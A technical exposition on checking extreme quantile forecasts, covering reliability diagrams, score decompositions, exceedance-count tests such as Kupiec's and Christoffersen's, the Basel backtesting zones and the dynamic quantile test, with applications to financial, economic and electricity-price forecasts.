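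Isotonic regression determines the bins, but it cannot make up for a lack of data. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that, for probability forecasts that vary continuously, the error of the isotonic curve shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases.

### Too few cases at the edge, or too many in one bin

The cases that matter most in a reliability diagram are usually those with the highest forecasts, because the forecaster saw the most danger in them. These few cases lie at the right-hand edge of the diagram.

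If the last bin of a diagram for level 0.99 contains 20 cases, the estimated 99% quantile can't be higher than the largest of those 20 outcomes. Even if the forecasts are perfect, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that all 20 outcomes fall below them. The curve then ends below the diagonal, and the forecasts look too high. In the worked example, the forecasts are too low, and outcomes exceed them 1.29% of the time. Forecasts that low would still have a 77% chance of looking too high.

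A wider bin or smoothing window includes more data but mixes extreme cases with moderate ones. For example, a bin of 1,000 days might contain 950 moderate days, on which outcomes exceed the forecast 99% quantile 1% of the time, and 50 dangerous days, on which they exceed it 5% of the time. The expected number of exceedances is 9.5 + 2.5 = 12, compared with 10 for a calibrated forecast. This difference would be hard to see in a plot, even though outcomes on the dangerous days exceed the forecast five times as often as they should.

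### Errors that cancel

Pooling can completely hide even large errors if they have opposite signs. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery constructed an example they call the unfocused forecaster. As in the earlier example with two forecasters, the outcomes are normal with variance 1 around a varying mean μ. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. One is centred on μ, and the other is centred one unit too high or too low, with equal probability.

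The true 99% quantile is μ + 2.33, but the forecaster gives μ + 3.08 when the bias is upward and μ + 2.08 when it is downward. Outcomes exceed the higher value 0.1% of the time and the lower one 1.9% of the time. These rates average 1%, so the forecasts have the correct overall coverage even though every one of them is wrong.

The same happens at every level. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at or below x. If the upward-biased forecast has its τ-quantile at μ + q, then by the definition of the mixture

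½ × [Φ(q) + Φ(q − 1)] = τ.

The downward-biased forecast is the same distribution moved down by one unit, so its τ-quantile is μ + q − 1. The outcome is at or below these two quantiles with probabilities Φ(q) and Φ(q − 1), whose average is τ. The PIT is therefore uniform, so no PIT histogram or P–P plot can reveal the errors, however many cases it includes.

They do raise the CRPS. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, Gneiting and colleagues found that it averaged 0.63 for the unfocused forecaster and 0.56 for an ideal one. They also tested an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which the forecast is randomly half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or too wide. Its PIT distribution differs from a uniform one by at most 0.0032, almost the same as in the worked example, and its histogram also looked flat. Yet outcomes exceed its 99% quantile 3.4% of the time when the forecast is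 too low and less than 0.3% of the time otherwise.

A quantile reliability diagram can expose the unfocused forecaster's errors, as Gneiting and Resin show, but only partly. A 99% quantile of 2.58 can come from an upward-biased forecast with μ = −0.5 or a downward-biased one with μ = 0.5. If μ is standard normal, the two cases are equally likely, so outcomes exceed forecasts of 2.58 exactly 1% of the time and the curve crosses the diagonal there. At a forecast of 4.58, an upward bias is much more likely than a downward one, and outcomes exceed the forecast only 0.3% of the time. The curve is therefore below the diagonal at high forecasts, and it is above the diagonal at low ones.

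Errors can still cancel when you look only at cases above a high threshold. Wessel and colleagues give an example in which a combined plot of such cases makes a heavy-tailed forecast look reasonably calibrated, although the forecast is wrong about both how often outcomes exceed the threshold and by how much.

### Drawing the tail so that it shows

The simplest remedy is to leave the points unsmoothed. If the worked example's forecast were right, the largest of 1,000 outcomes would lie between 4.5 and 8.5 in 90% of samples. The largest outcome actually has a median of 9.3 and exceeds 8.5 in about 60% of samples. An unsmoothed Q–Q plot that shows this 90% range for the largest point would therefore reveal the error in most samples, using a tiny fraction of the data the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs.

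However, this evidence is only one outcome, so someone who likes the forecast can dismiss it as a fluke or a faulty measurement. It also doesn't show whether the 99% quantile is wrong or only the quantiles further out.

For forecasts that change from case to case, a residual quantile plot converts the PIT values to a scale that stretches the upper end. On the exponential scale, −ln(1 − PIT), every tenfold increase in rarity takes up the same distance, so with 1,000 cases the top 1% gets about a third of the axis instead of a hundredth. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir used this plot in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) to check estimates of daily peak wind speed.

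Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir used a similar scale on 3,104 days of data from Valkenburg in the Netherlands. Including other weather measurements from the same day, such as average wind and air pressure, cut their models' CRPS from about 2.5 to 0.8 metres per second. The lowest 99% of the converted values were mostly within the range expected by chance, but the three main models significantly underestimated the top 1% (about 31 days).

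Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir then split the days by average wind speed. In the windiest quarter, all the models were well calibrated. The large errors occurred only on calmer days, when dangerous gusts are very unlikely, so they thought the errors probably mattered little for predicting gusts. The outcomes at the top of a PIT scale are those that were most surprising given the forecast, not necessarily the largest. Splitting the data this way is fair only if the groups are based on information known before the outcomes.

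Another option is to plot the observed share of exceedances against the forecast probability on logarithmic axes. Equal ratios then appear as equal distances, so the growing ratio of actual to intended exceedances in the worked example appears as a widening gap between the points and the diagonal. But a sample of 1,000 may well contain no exceedances of the 99.9% quantile, and a logarithmic axis cannot show zero.

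Evaluators can also draw a separate reliability diagram for each tail level. In the worked example, suppose that each case has its own scale, known to the forecaster, which multiplies both the outcome and the forecast and so leaves the PIT values unchanged. With unlimited data, the curve would follow the diagonal exactly at level 0.9, but lie 11% above it at 0.99 and 49% above it at 0.999. Real samples still have few cases at the edge, so a histogram of the forecasts under the diagram helps readers see how little data supports each part of the curve.

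Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of band that show this uncertainty. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far the curve would stray from it by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. They make it by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the forecasts, redrawing the curve each time and marking the range that contains, say, 90% of the curves at each point. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true curve may lie.

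Both kinds of band assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable. When only a quantile is available, rather than a full distribution to simulate from, Gneiting and Resin reshuffle the forecast errors among the cases, a method they call "crude yet viable". This method requires that the size of the errors doesn't depend on the forecast. In the version of the worked example with varying scales, errors are larger when the forecast is higher, so the band would be too narrow at the edge. A curve inside a wide band is also weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

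Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, avoids smoothing. For level 0.99, the method sorts the cases from lowest forecast to highest and keeps a running total, adding 0.99 whenever the observation exceeds the forecast and subtracting 0.01 otherwise. If the forecasts are calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. If it climbs steadily over some range of forecasts, those forecasts are too low.

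The test statistic is the total's largest distance from zero, divided by √(0.99 × 0.01 × n), and its 5% critical value is 2.24. In the worked example with varying scales, the expected total reaches that value after about 5,800 cases. The Anderson–Darling test needs 45,000 because it doesn't use all the data to check a single tail level, as this test does. The method applies only when each outcome is known before the next forecast is due.

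### Splitting the score into three parts

A reliability diagram also provides a way to take the average score apart. The curve gives a recalibrated value for each forecast, namely the observed quantile after forecasts of that size. Comparing the pinball losses of the original forecasts, the recalibrated ones and a constant forecast gives

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

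Uncertainty is the loss of the constant forecast used in R¹. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that constant forecast, and miscalibration is how much they improve on the original forecasts. Gneiting and Resin point out that R¹ is discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. A low R¹ can therefore come from forecasts that are informative but miscalibrated or from forecasts that contain little information. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) splits the CRPS in the same way, and *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) does so for the score of prediction intervals.

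Gneiting and Resin applied the method to the Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts. At level 0.75, miscalibration generally grew and discrimination shrank at longer horizons, and from four quarters ahead a constant forecast would have done better. They didn't test a tail level. Even 20 years of quarterly forecasts would give only 80 cases, of which an average of 0.8 would be expected to exceed the 99% quantile.

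The estimated parts are hard to interpret without a measure of chance variation. In the original worked example, where the forecast never changes, discrimination at level 0.99 is zero and the real miscalibration is the forecast's extra loss, 0.0005. But estimated miscalibration can never be negative, because the recalibrated value is the best fit to the same data. With 1,000 cases, even a perfect forecast's estimated miscalibration would average about 0.0007, more than the real miscalibration of the wrong forecast.

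In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) developed the first large-sample tests of whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or discrimination. Their method recalibrates forecasts with a straight line, fitted by quantile regression, instead of an isotonic curve. A line is less prone to overfitting, and its statistical behaviour is easier to work out, particularly for time series.

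One of their applications is Value-at-Risk (VaR), the finance industry's name for a quantile forecast of loss. They compared three models' daily forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022. HAR uses price movements within each day, GARCH is a standard volatility model, and historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of returns over the past 250 trading days. The p-values come from a test of whether the fitted line is the diagonal.

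| Model | Average loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

HAR has the best score but the worst miscalibration. HAR and GARCH adapt quickly to changing markets, but they assume normally distributed residuals, which probably makes their tails too light. Historical simulation is the only model that passes the calibration test, but its score is significantly worse than the others' because it reacts slowly when a crisis begins. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based only on calibration could therefore reject the most informative model and accept the least informative one.

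These results depend on few extreme days, since 14 years of trading should contain only about 35 exceedances of a 1% quantile. Bröcker also points out that some miscalibrated forecasts will pass any test based on fitting a straight line, because the best-fitting line for recalibrating them is the diagonal.

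## Is the extreme quantile exceeded as often as it should be?

Averages and plots give the tail little weight because they mix extreme cases with ordinary ones. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing one tail level τ, counting how many of the n outcomes exceed their forecast τ-quantile, and comparing that count with the expected n(1 − τ). For the 99% quantile and 1,000 cases, the expected count is 10. The count uses every case and needs no bins or smoothing.

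### How far from 10 is too far?

Even with perfect forecasts, the count will usually differ from 10 by chance. If the cases are independent, the number of exceedances X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) × (1 − τ)^x × τ^(n − x).

The exact binomial test adds up these probabilities for all counts at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose an evaluator finds 17 exceedances. If the forecast were correct, 17 or more would occur in only 2.6% of samples. An evaluator concerned only about forecasts that are too low would use this figure, while one also concerned about forecasts that are too high might double it, to 5.3%.

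Paul Kupiec proposed the most widely used alternative in 1995. It compares the probability of the observed data under two exceedance rates: the observed rate, x/n, and the intended rate, 1 − τ. Twice the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is

LR = 2 × [x ln(x / (n(1 − τ))) + (n − x) ln((n − x) / (nτ))].

LR is zero when the count equals its expected value and grows as the count moves above or below it. For a correct forecast and a large sample, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 17 exceedances in 1,000 cases, the first term is 17 × ln(1.7) = 9.021 and the second is 983 × ln(983/990) = −6.975. Their sum is 2.046. LR is twice that, 4.09, which is above 3.84, so the forecast fails.

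However, the forecast only just fails, and it would have passed the doubled exact test. A forecast passes Kupiec's test here if there are 5 to 16 exceedances, and a correct forecast falls outside that range in 5.5% of samples, slightly more than the nominal 5%. A result this close to the threshold is better treated as a warning than as proof that the forecast is wrong.

Passing Kupiec's test is also weak evidence that a quantile forecast is correct. In 1,000 cases, we would expect about 13 exceedances of the 99% quantile in the worked example, rather than the 10 expected if the quantile were correct, yet the forecast would pass the test in about 84% of samples of that size.

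Coverage should also be checked on data that were not used to fit the model. A quantile regression with a freely fitted constant has almost exactly the right coverage on the data used to fit it, because fitting minimises the pinball loss. This is weak evidence about its coverage on the next year's data.

### Each tail needs its own count

Forecasters often issue a central interval instead of a single quantile. A 98% interval runs from the 1% quantile to the 99% quantile, so 1% of outcomes should fall below it and 1% above it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outcomes lie above the interval and none below. The interval covers exactly 98% of outcomes, so Kupiec's test of the whole interval gives an LR of zero, the best possible result.

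Yet both ends of the interval are wrong. Outcomes exceed the upper quantile twice as often as they should, which gives an LR of 7.8. None of the 1,000 outcomes fall below the 1% quantile, which gives an LR of 20.1. If the forecast were correct, the chance of this would be less than 0.005%. The whole interval is too low, and someone who relied on its upper end would face twice the intended risk.

The same kind of cancellation can occur across series. In *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026), Chen and Zhou simulated 100 series of 500 cases each, with an intended exceedance rate of 1%. The true rate was 2.5% in 20 of the series, 0.5% in 60 and 1% in the other 20. These rates average exactly 1%, so a test of the pooled count had little power to detect that 80 of the 100 forecasts were wrong. Testing each series alone also failed, because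 each had only about five expected exceedances.

Their solution is to pool overlapping groups of series and look at the group that deviates most. Suppose the 100 series are arranged in a circle, and every run of 49 neighbours forms a group. Moving a group along by one place drops one series and adds another. If both groups have the right total, those two series must have the same error in their exceedance rates. Stepping 49 places at a time around the circle eventually reaches every series, so if all the groups are right, all 100 errors are equal. Since the errors in each group also sum to zero, every error must be zero. Nonzero errors therefore can't cancel in every group, although a real sample may still be too small to reveal them.

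### Testing several tail levels together

A forecast can be right at one tail level and wrong further out, so it makes sense to check several levels. But each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The counts also overlap, since every observation that exceeds the 99% quantile also exceeds the 97.5% quantile.

A joint test handles both problems by sorting outcomes into separate bands. For levels 0.975 and 0.99, the bands are below the 97.5% quantile, between the two quantiles, and above the 99% quantile. In 1,000 cases, a correct forecast should put 975, 15 and 10 outcomes in them on average. If O is the observed number in a band and E the expected number, the test statistic is

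LR = 2 × the sum over bands of O ln(O/E).

With only two bands, this is Kupiec's formula. With three, the 5% critical value is 5.99.

Suppose the observed counts are 975, 8 and 17. The 97.5% quantile has exactly the intended 25 exceedances, so its own test gives an LR of zero. The test of the 99% quantile gives 4.09, as before. The joint test gives 7.98, which a correct forecast would exceed only about 2% of the time. The evidence is stronger because too many of the 25 large outcomes are very large, a typical sign of a forecast whose tail is too light. However, the critical value is reliable only when each band has a reasonable expected count. A band above the 99.9% quantile would have an expected count of 1 here, so simulating the test statistic would be safer.

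Averaging the coverage error over all levels from 0.01 to 0.99 can again hide a poor forecast of an extreme quantile. In the worked example, the forecast's coverage is exact at 95 of those 99 levels, and the average absolute error is 0.006 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, chance alone would give a perfect forecast an average error of about 1 percentage point. Like the CRPS, the average measures differences in probability, not ratios.

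### The Basel rule for banks

The best-known use of exceedance counts is in banking. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, published its *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996) for banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. These banks have a reason to understate their risk, since a lower VaR means less required capital. The Committee wanted to give them an incentive to keep improving their models, and it chose to count exceedances because counting is simple and needs few assumptions. The main assumption is that exceedances on different days are independent.

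The current version is in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of its consolidated standards. Each day, the bank compares its loss with the 99% VaR it forecast for that day. It counts the exceedances, called exceptions, over the past 250 trading days. It makes one count using actual profits and losses and another using those it would have had if its positions had not changed during the day, and the higher count applies. A day with missing figures counts as an exception.

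The count puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind the zones, assuming independent days:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if it is 98% | Chance if it is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
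| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

No single cut-off would work well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about 11% of accurate models but accept 44% of models whose exceptions are twice as frequent as intended. The Basel Committee therefore treats the amber zone as inconclusive and raises the capital requirement in steps. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may forbid the model's use.

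The steps in the multiplier are meant to bring the bank back to roughly 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. If losses were normally distributed, the 99% quantile would be about 1.13 times the 98% quantile, so the multiplier rises by that factor, from 1.50 to 1.70. This increase would be too small if losses had heavier tails, and the Basel Committee allowed for that when it set the other steps.

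The rule only penalises too many exceptions. A bank with none stays in the green zone, although an accurate model would have none in only 8% of years. This suits supervisors, who want banks to hold enough capital, but it means a green result doesn't show that the VaR is accurate. The rule also doesn't reliably detect moderate errors. The forecast in the worked example would be green in about 78% of years.

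An individual trading desk that has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, within 12 months has to use a standard formula for its capital instead of the bank's model. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions at 99% and 6.25 at 97.5%, so these limits detect only gross failures. The two limits are applied separately rather than as a joint test.

The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force by themselves. The Committee has marked the 1996 document as superseded, and the current chapter has an effective date of 1 January 2023, but the Committee relies on its members to put the standards into national rules, so what a bank must do depends on its country. The Central Bank of Bahrain, for example, wrote the 250-day count and the three zones into its rulebook in 2007. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III*, which compares the latest reforms in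 the EU, the UK and the US, describes their implementation as fragmented.

### What the counts have found in economics

Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026), in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, used a single model to forecast 116 monthly US economic and financial series from a few common factors. For growth measures, they checked how often outcomes fell below the 5% quantile forecast a year ahead, and for inflation, how often outcomes rose above the 95% quantile. The confidence interval for the share of outcomes beyond the quantile included the intended 5% for 51 of 60 growth series and 17 of 24 inflation series.

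If the forecasts were perfect, 95% confidence intervals would miss the intended value in about 3 of the 60 cases and 1 of the 24. They missed it in 9 and 7, which is probably more than chance would produce, although related series tend to fail together. In every miss, the forecast was too cautious and too few outcomes fell in the tail. Forecasts for financial series three months ahead did worse, again because their tails were too wide.

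This is encouraging, but Caldara and colleagues made these checks on the same data they used to estimate the model. The sample contains about 560 monthly forecasts, which should give about 28 outcomes in a 5% tail, but year-ahead forecasts issued in neighbouring months overlap, so they carry less information than 560 independent forecasts would. More than 90% of series passed in recessions, but with only 63 observations, each series was expected to have about 3 tail outcomes. The checks also cover only quantiles from 5% to 95%, so the forecast in the worked example would have passed, because its coverage at 95% is exactly right.

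*Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of much more extreme quantiles, with alarming results. It introduced a method that combines random forests with extreme value theory and compared it with four others on the weekly wages of about 32,500 American men in the 1980 census. The men were divided into five groups, and each group was left out in turn for testing. Forecasts were scored by the difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the standard deviation that chance would produce. The absolute value of this score should average about 0.8 for a correct forecast.

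| Level | Best of the five methods | Worst of the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| 0.995 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.9999 | 467 | 489 |

Vidagbandji and colleagues use these values to rank the methods, and their own method comes first at the three highest levels. But by the same measure, every method fails at every level. The failures at the top two levels must come from too many exceedances, because a forecast that was far too high could produce a value of at most about 6 in a group of 6,500 men. In a group that size, a value of 467 would mean about 377 exceedances of a quantile that fewer than one man should exceed on average.

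That is 5.8% of the group, and the winning method's value at 0.995 also implies nearly 6%. A quantile at 0.9999 should be exceeded one-fiftieth as often as one at 0.995, so there may be a problem with how the test matched forecasts to outcomes as well as with the forecast tails. Either way, a ranking alone would have hidden the problem. The exceedance count reveals it because, unlike an average loss, the count has a known correct value.

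### Electricity prices

Electricity prices jump when demand is high or power stations fail, so their tails matter to traders. Uniejewski (2024), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, compared nine methods of forecasting hourly prices in Germany and Spain over 2,377 days, from June 2017 to the end of 2023. Here are four of them, on the German market:

| Method | Average pinball loss, 99 percentiles | Average pinball loss, ten outermost percentiles | Coverage of the 90% interval |
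|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed quantile regression (SQRF) | 5.782 | 1.705 | 88.1% |
| Ordinary quantile regression (QRF) | 5.785 | 1.722 | 86.2% |
| Ordinary quantile regression (QRA) | 5.869 | 1.845 | 84.1% |
| Conformal prediction | 5.873 | 1.779 | 87.8% |

QRA fits one regression to five price forecasts, while QRF fits a separate regression to each and averages the results. SQRF is QRF with a smoothed pinball loss, which tends to give wider intervals. Conformal prediction sets its interval widths from the size of recent errors.

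The average loss over 99 percentiles varies by less than 2% across the nine methods. SQRF and QRF are almost tied on this loss, but 11.9% of prices fall outside SQRF's 90% interval and 13.8% fall outside QRF's. Conformal prediction has the worst average loss but the second-best coverage. Averaging the loss over only the ten outermost percentiles separates the methods more clearly, with an 8% gap between best and worst, but it doesn't show that all the intervals are too narrow.

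Uniejewski ran Kupiec's test separately for each hour of the day. At the 90% level, only SQRF passed for at least half the hours, and it did so only in Spain and only with the more lenient critical value of 6.63, which a correct forecast exceeds 1% of the time. Its average coverage there was 88.6%. For one hour of the day over 2,377 days, that coverage gives an LR statistic of about 5.0, which is above the usual critical value of 3.84, so the forecast would fail. With this much data, the test detects errors that some users might accept. It also counts misses on both sides of the interval together, so it doesn't show whether the methods understated price spikes or collapses.

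Coverage can also help to choose between models. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) simulates a company that trades with a battery on the German market. Each day, the company picks the hours with the lowest and highest median price forecasts. It bids to buy in the cheap hour at an upper quantile of the forecast price and offers to sell in the expensive hour at a lower quantile. It takes each day's forecasts from whichever of nine models did best over the past 30 days, and the study compares six ways of deciding which did best.

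Ranking the models by coverage in the two traded hours gave a higher profit per megawatt-hour than ranking them by coverage over all 24 hours or by any of four versions of the pinball loss, at almost all interval levels from 50% to 98%. Of those four versions, the average over all hours and percentiles did best.

The winning measure has a built-in advantage, though. It counts a success only when the price in the cheap hour is below the bid and the price in the expensive hour is above the offer, which is when the market would accept both orders. So the result mainly supports checking the quantiles a decision depends on, in the cases where it depends on them. It isn't good evidence about extreme quantiles, because at the 98% level the two quantiles together would average only 0.6 misses in 30 days, and many models would be tied.

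### A constant quantile can pass

The main weakness of all these tests is that they measure only how often exceedances happen, not when. A forecaster could issue an absurdly high value on 99 days out of every 100 and an absurdly low one on the remaining day. These forecasts would be worthless, yet they would give exactly 10 exceedances in 1,000 days and an LR of zero.

Nobody would seriously do this, but using a constant quantile taken from historical data is a milder and more common case. It can also pass a check of how often the quantile is exceeded while giving no information about when the risk is high.

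Coverage tests also can't rank the forecasts that pass. Chen and Zhou compared three ways of forecasting the 99% VaR of 92 large American stocks over 502 days. All three used the same model of changing volatility and differed only in how they estimated the tail of the residuals. They all passed the coverage test, with p-values between 0.70 and 0.91, but a test based on a consistent score for the quantile found a difference between every pair, with p-values below 0.001. A fitted skewed t-distribution did best, an extreme-value estimate came second, and the plain quantile of past residuals came last.

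A quantile forecast can be exceeded as often as it should be overall and still be badly wrong in particular conditions. In the earlier example of two forecasters, the one who ignores the varying mean always gives a 99% quantile of 3.29. Outcomes exceed it 1% of the time overall, as they should, but only 0.05% of the time when the mean is 0 and almost 10% of the time when the mean is 2.

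## Do the exceedances come together when risk is high?

The forecaster who ignored the varying mean had the right number of exceedances, but anyone who knew the mean could have predicted when most of them would occur. A forecast has conditional coverage if nobody can do this. Given everything known when the forecast was issued, the chance of an exceedance must be 1 − τ every time:

P(outcome > forecast | what was known) = 1 − τ.

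Average coverage is much easier to achieve, because forecasts that are too high in calm periods can offset forecasts that are too low in turbulent ones. Suppose outcomes are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 2 on turbulent days, and one day in five is turbulent. A forecaster who always issues the long-run 99% quantile will forecast 3.32 every day.

| | Calm days | Turbulent days |
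|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 80% | 20% |
| True 99% quantile | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| Forecast | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Chance of an exceedance | 0.04% | 4.8% |

The average chance of an exceedance is 1%, as intended, but nearly all of the 10 exceedances expected in 1,000 days fall on the 200 turbulent days. This is a fault only if the forecaster could have known which days would be turbulent. If turbulence were unpredictable, 3.32 would be the correct forecast every day.

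Large price moves tend to follow other large moves, so markets give some warning. Aich, Aich and Jain (2025), in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, compared ten ways of forecasting 95% intervals for returns on 13 financial series from 2019 to 2025. For the S&P 500, historical simulation, based on the past year's returns, covered 93% of outcomes overall but only 65% from February to April 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. GARCH-t, a volatility model with heavy tails, covered 95% in both periods. On gold, however, GARCH-t's coverage fell from 93% to 71%. These three months contain only 55 observations, and people single them out because of what happened in them, whereas a fair test would choose its cases using only what was known beforehand.

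### Christoffersen's test

All past exceedances are known when a one-day-ahead forecast is made. If the forecasts have conditional coverage, the chance of an exceedance is, say, 1% whatever happened earlier, so an exceedance yesterday can't make one today more likely. The exceedances are therefore independent.

Peter Christoffersen built a test on this. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most earlier work tested only average coverage and assumed that the spread of the errors never changed. The test sorts each pair of neighbouring days by whether the first and the second day had an exceedance. Take 1,000 days of 99% forecasts with exactly 10 exceedances, 4 of which came on the day after another. If the first and last days had none, the 999 pairs are:

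| | No exceedance the next day | Exceedance the next day |
|---|---|---|
| No exceedance today | 983 | 6 |
| Exceedance today | 6 | 4 |

The exceedance rate is 6/989, or 0.6%, after an ordinary day and 4/10, or 40%, after an exceedance. The test compares how probable the data are under these two separate rates and under a single rate of 10/999. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, give the formulas. With separate rates a and b, the logarithm of the probability is

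983 ln(1 − a) + 6 ln(a) + 6 ln(1 − b) + 4 ln(b),

which is −43.34 when a = 6/989 and b = 4/10. With a single rate it is −55.99. Twice the difference is the independence ratio, 25.3. If exceedances were independent, it would be above 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples, so the forecast clearly fails.

Christoffersen's joint test of conditional coverage adds this ratio to Kupiec's and compares the sum with 5.99. Kupiec's ratio is zero here because average coverage is perfect, so the sum is 25.3 and the forecast fails this test too.

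The forecast in the original worked example has the opposite fault. If the cases are independent, its exceedances occur 1.29% of the time in every circumstance, so they don't cluster, and even a perfect test of independence would not detect the fault.

### Clusters without consecutive days

Christoffersen's test compares each day only with the day before. If the same 10 exceedances had come on every second day of a 19-day period, they would form an extreme cluster, but no exceedance would come the day after another, and the independence ratio would be only 0.2.

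The calm and turbulent days are a more realistic example of the same problem. If turbulent spells last 50 days on average, an exceedance of the constant forecast is followed by another the next day about 4.6% of the time. That is far more than 1%, but 10 exceedances in 1,000 days would still produce only about 0.5 consecutive pairs on average. Even with one pair, the ratio is 2.97 and the forecast passes, so the test would usually miss this fault.

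Christoffersen and Pelletier proposed looking at the number of days between exceedances instead. If a 99% forecast is correct, the chance of an exceedance today is 1% however long ago the last one was. The chance that the next exceedance comes exactly d days after the last is then 0.99^(d−1) × 0.01, and the average gap is 100 days. When exceedances cluster, the daily chance is high just after an exceedance and then falls, which produces too many short gaps and too many long ones.

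Christoffersen and Pelletier test for this by fitting a Weibull distribution to the gaps between exceedances. Its parameter b equals 1 when the chance of another exceedance stays constant and is below 1 when that chance falls with the time since the last one. In the example of exceedances on every second day, all nine gaps are two days long, although a correct forecast would produce a gap that short only 2% of the time. When they simulated banks that use historical simulation, they found that tests based on gaps detected faults more often than the one-day test in many realistic situations.

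In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) studied intraday FTSE 100 index futures and showed that Christoffersen's original test is inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle. For example, if hourly forecasts ignored the fact that the first hour of trading is the most volatile, many exceedances would fall in that hour, but a whole trading day apart. Clements and Taylor considered a regression-based test instead, which can take the time of day into account.

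### The dynamic quantile test

Worthless forecasts can pass even a perfect test of independence. One example is the earlier forecaster who issues absurdly high values on 99% of days and absurdly low ones on the rest. If this forecaster picks the low days at random, the exceedances are completely independent, but anyone who sees the day's forecast knows whether an exceedance will occur.

The dynamic quantile test, which Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli published in 2004, catches this by including the forecast itself. Let I be 1 on a day with an exceedance and 0 otherwise. The test regresses I − (1 − τ) on a constant and on variables known before the outcome:

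I − (1 − τ) = b₀ + b₁ × (yesterday's I) + b₂ × (today's forecast) + … + error.

If the forecast has conditional coverage, nothing known in advance helps to predict exceedances, so every coefficient is zero. A nonzero constant indicates that the average exceedance rate is wrong, nonzero coefficients on past exceedances indicate clustering, and a nonzero coefficient on the forecast indicates errors that vary with the level of risk forecast. An evaluator can add recent volatility, the day of the week or anything else known in advance.

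The test statistic is the sum of the squared fitted values divided by τ(1 − τ). For a large sample, the evaluator compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per coefficient.

This works well for the calm and turbulent days. Suppose all 10 exceedances fell on the 200 turbulent days, and the regression includes only a constant and a marker for turbulent days. The fitted values are then the average errors in the two groups. The exceedance rate was 5% on turbulent days, 0.04 too high, and zero on calm days, 0.01 too low. The statistic is

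(200 × 0.04² + 800 × 0.01²) / 0.0099 = 40,

compared with a critical value of 5.99. Christoffersen's test usually misses this fault, but a single well-chosen variable makes it obvious.

Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2007), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, compared many tests on simulated profits and losses that resembled a real bank's. Their version of the dynamic quantile test used a logit regression, which suits outcomes that can only be 0 or 1. It performed best overall, although tests based on the gaps between exceedances also did well in many cases. Berkowitz and his coauthors simulated the p-values because exceedances are too rare for large-sample critical values to be reliable.

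### Where the tests disagree

Aich and colleagues applied all three tests to 1,448 forecasts of the 2.5% quantile of returns for each of 13 series. The table shows how many series each method passed at the 5% significance level.

| Method | Kupiec | Christoffersen, joint | Dynamic quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered historical simulation | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| GARCH with an extreme-value tail | 13 | 13 | 11 |
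| GARCH-t | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| One-sided conformal method | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Historical simulation | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| RiskMetrics | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The conformal method uses only the 60 most recent errors to adjust its forecasts, so its row is for a level of 1/61, or about 1.6%, rather than 2.5%. It passed Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests on every series, but the dynamic quantile test rejected it on 11 of the 13. Its exceedances were about as frequent as they should be, but past exceedances or the forecast itself could help predict them.

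Even the two best methods had trouble with gold. Filtered historical simulation, which rescales past returns to match current volatility, had 48 exceedances, and GARCH with an extreme-value tail had 44, compared with about 36 expected. Both passed the coverage test and the joint test, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.42, but failed the dynamic quantile test, with p-values below 0.001.

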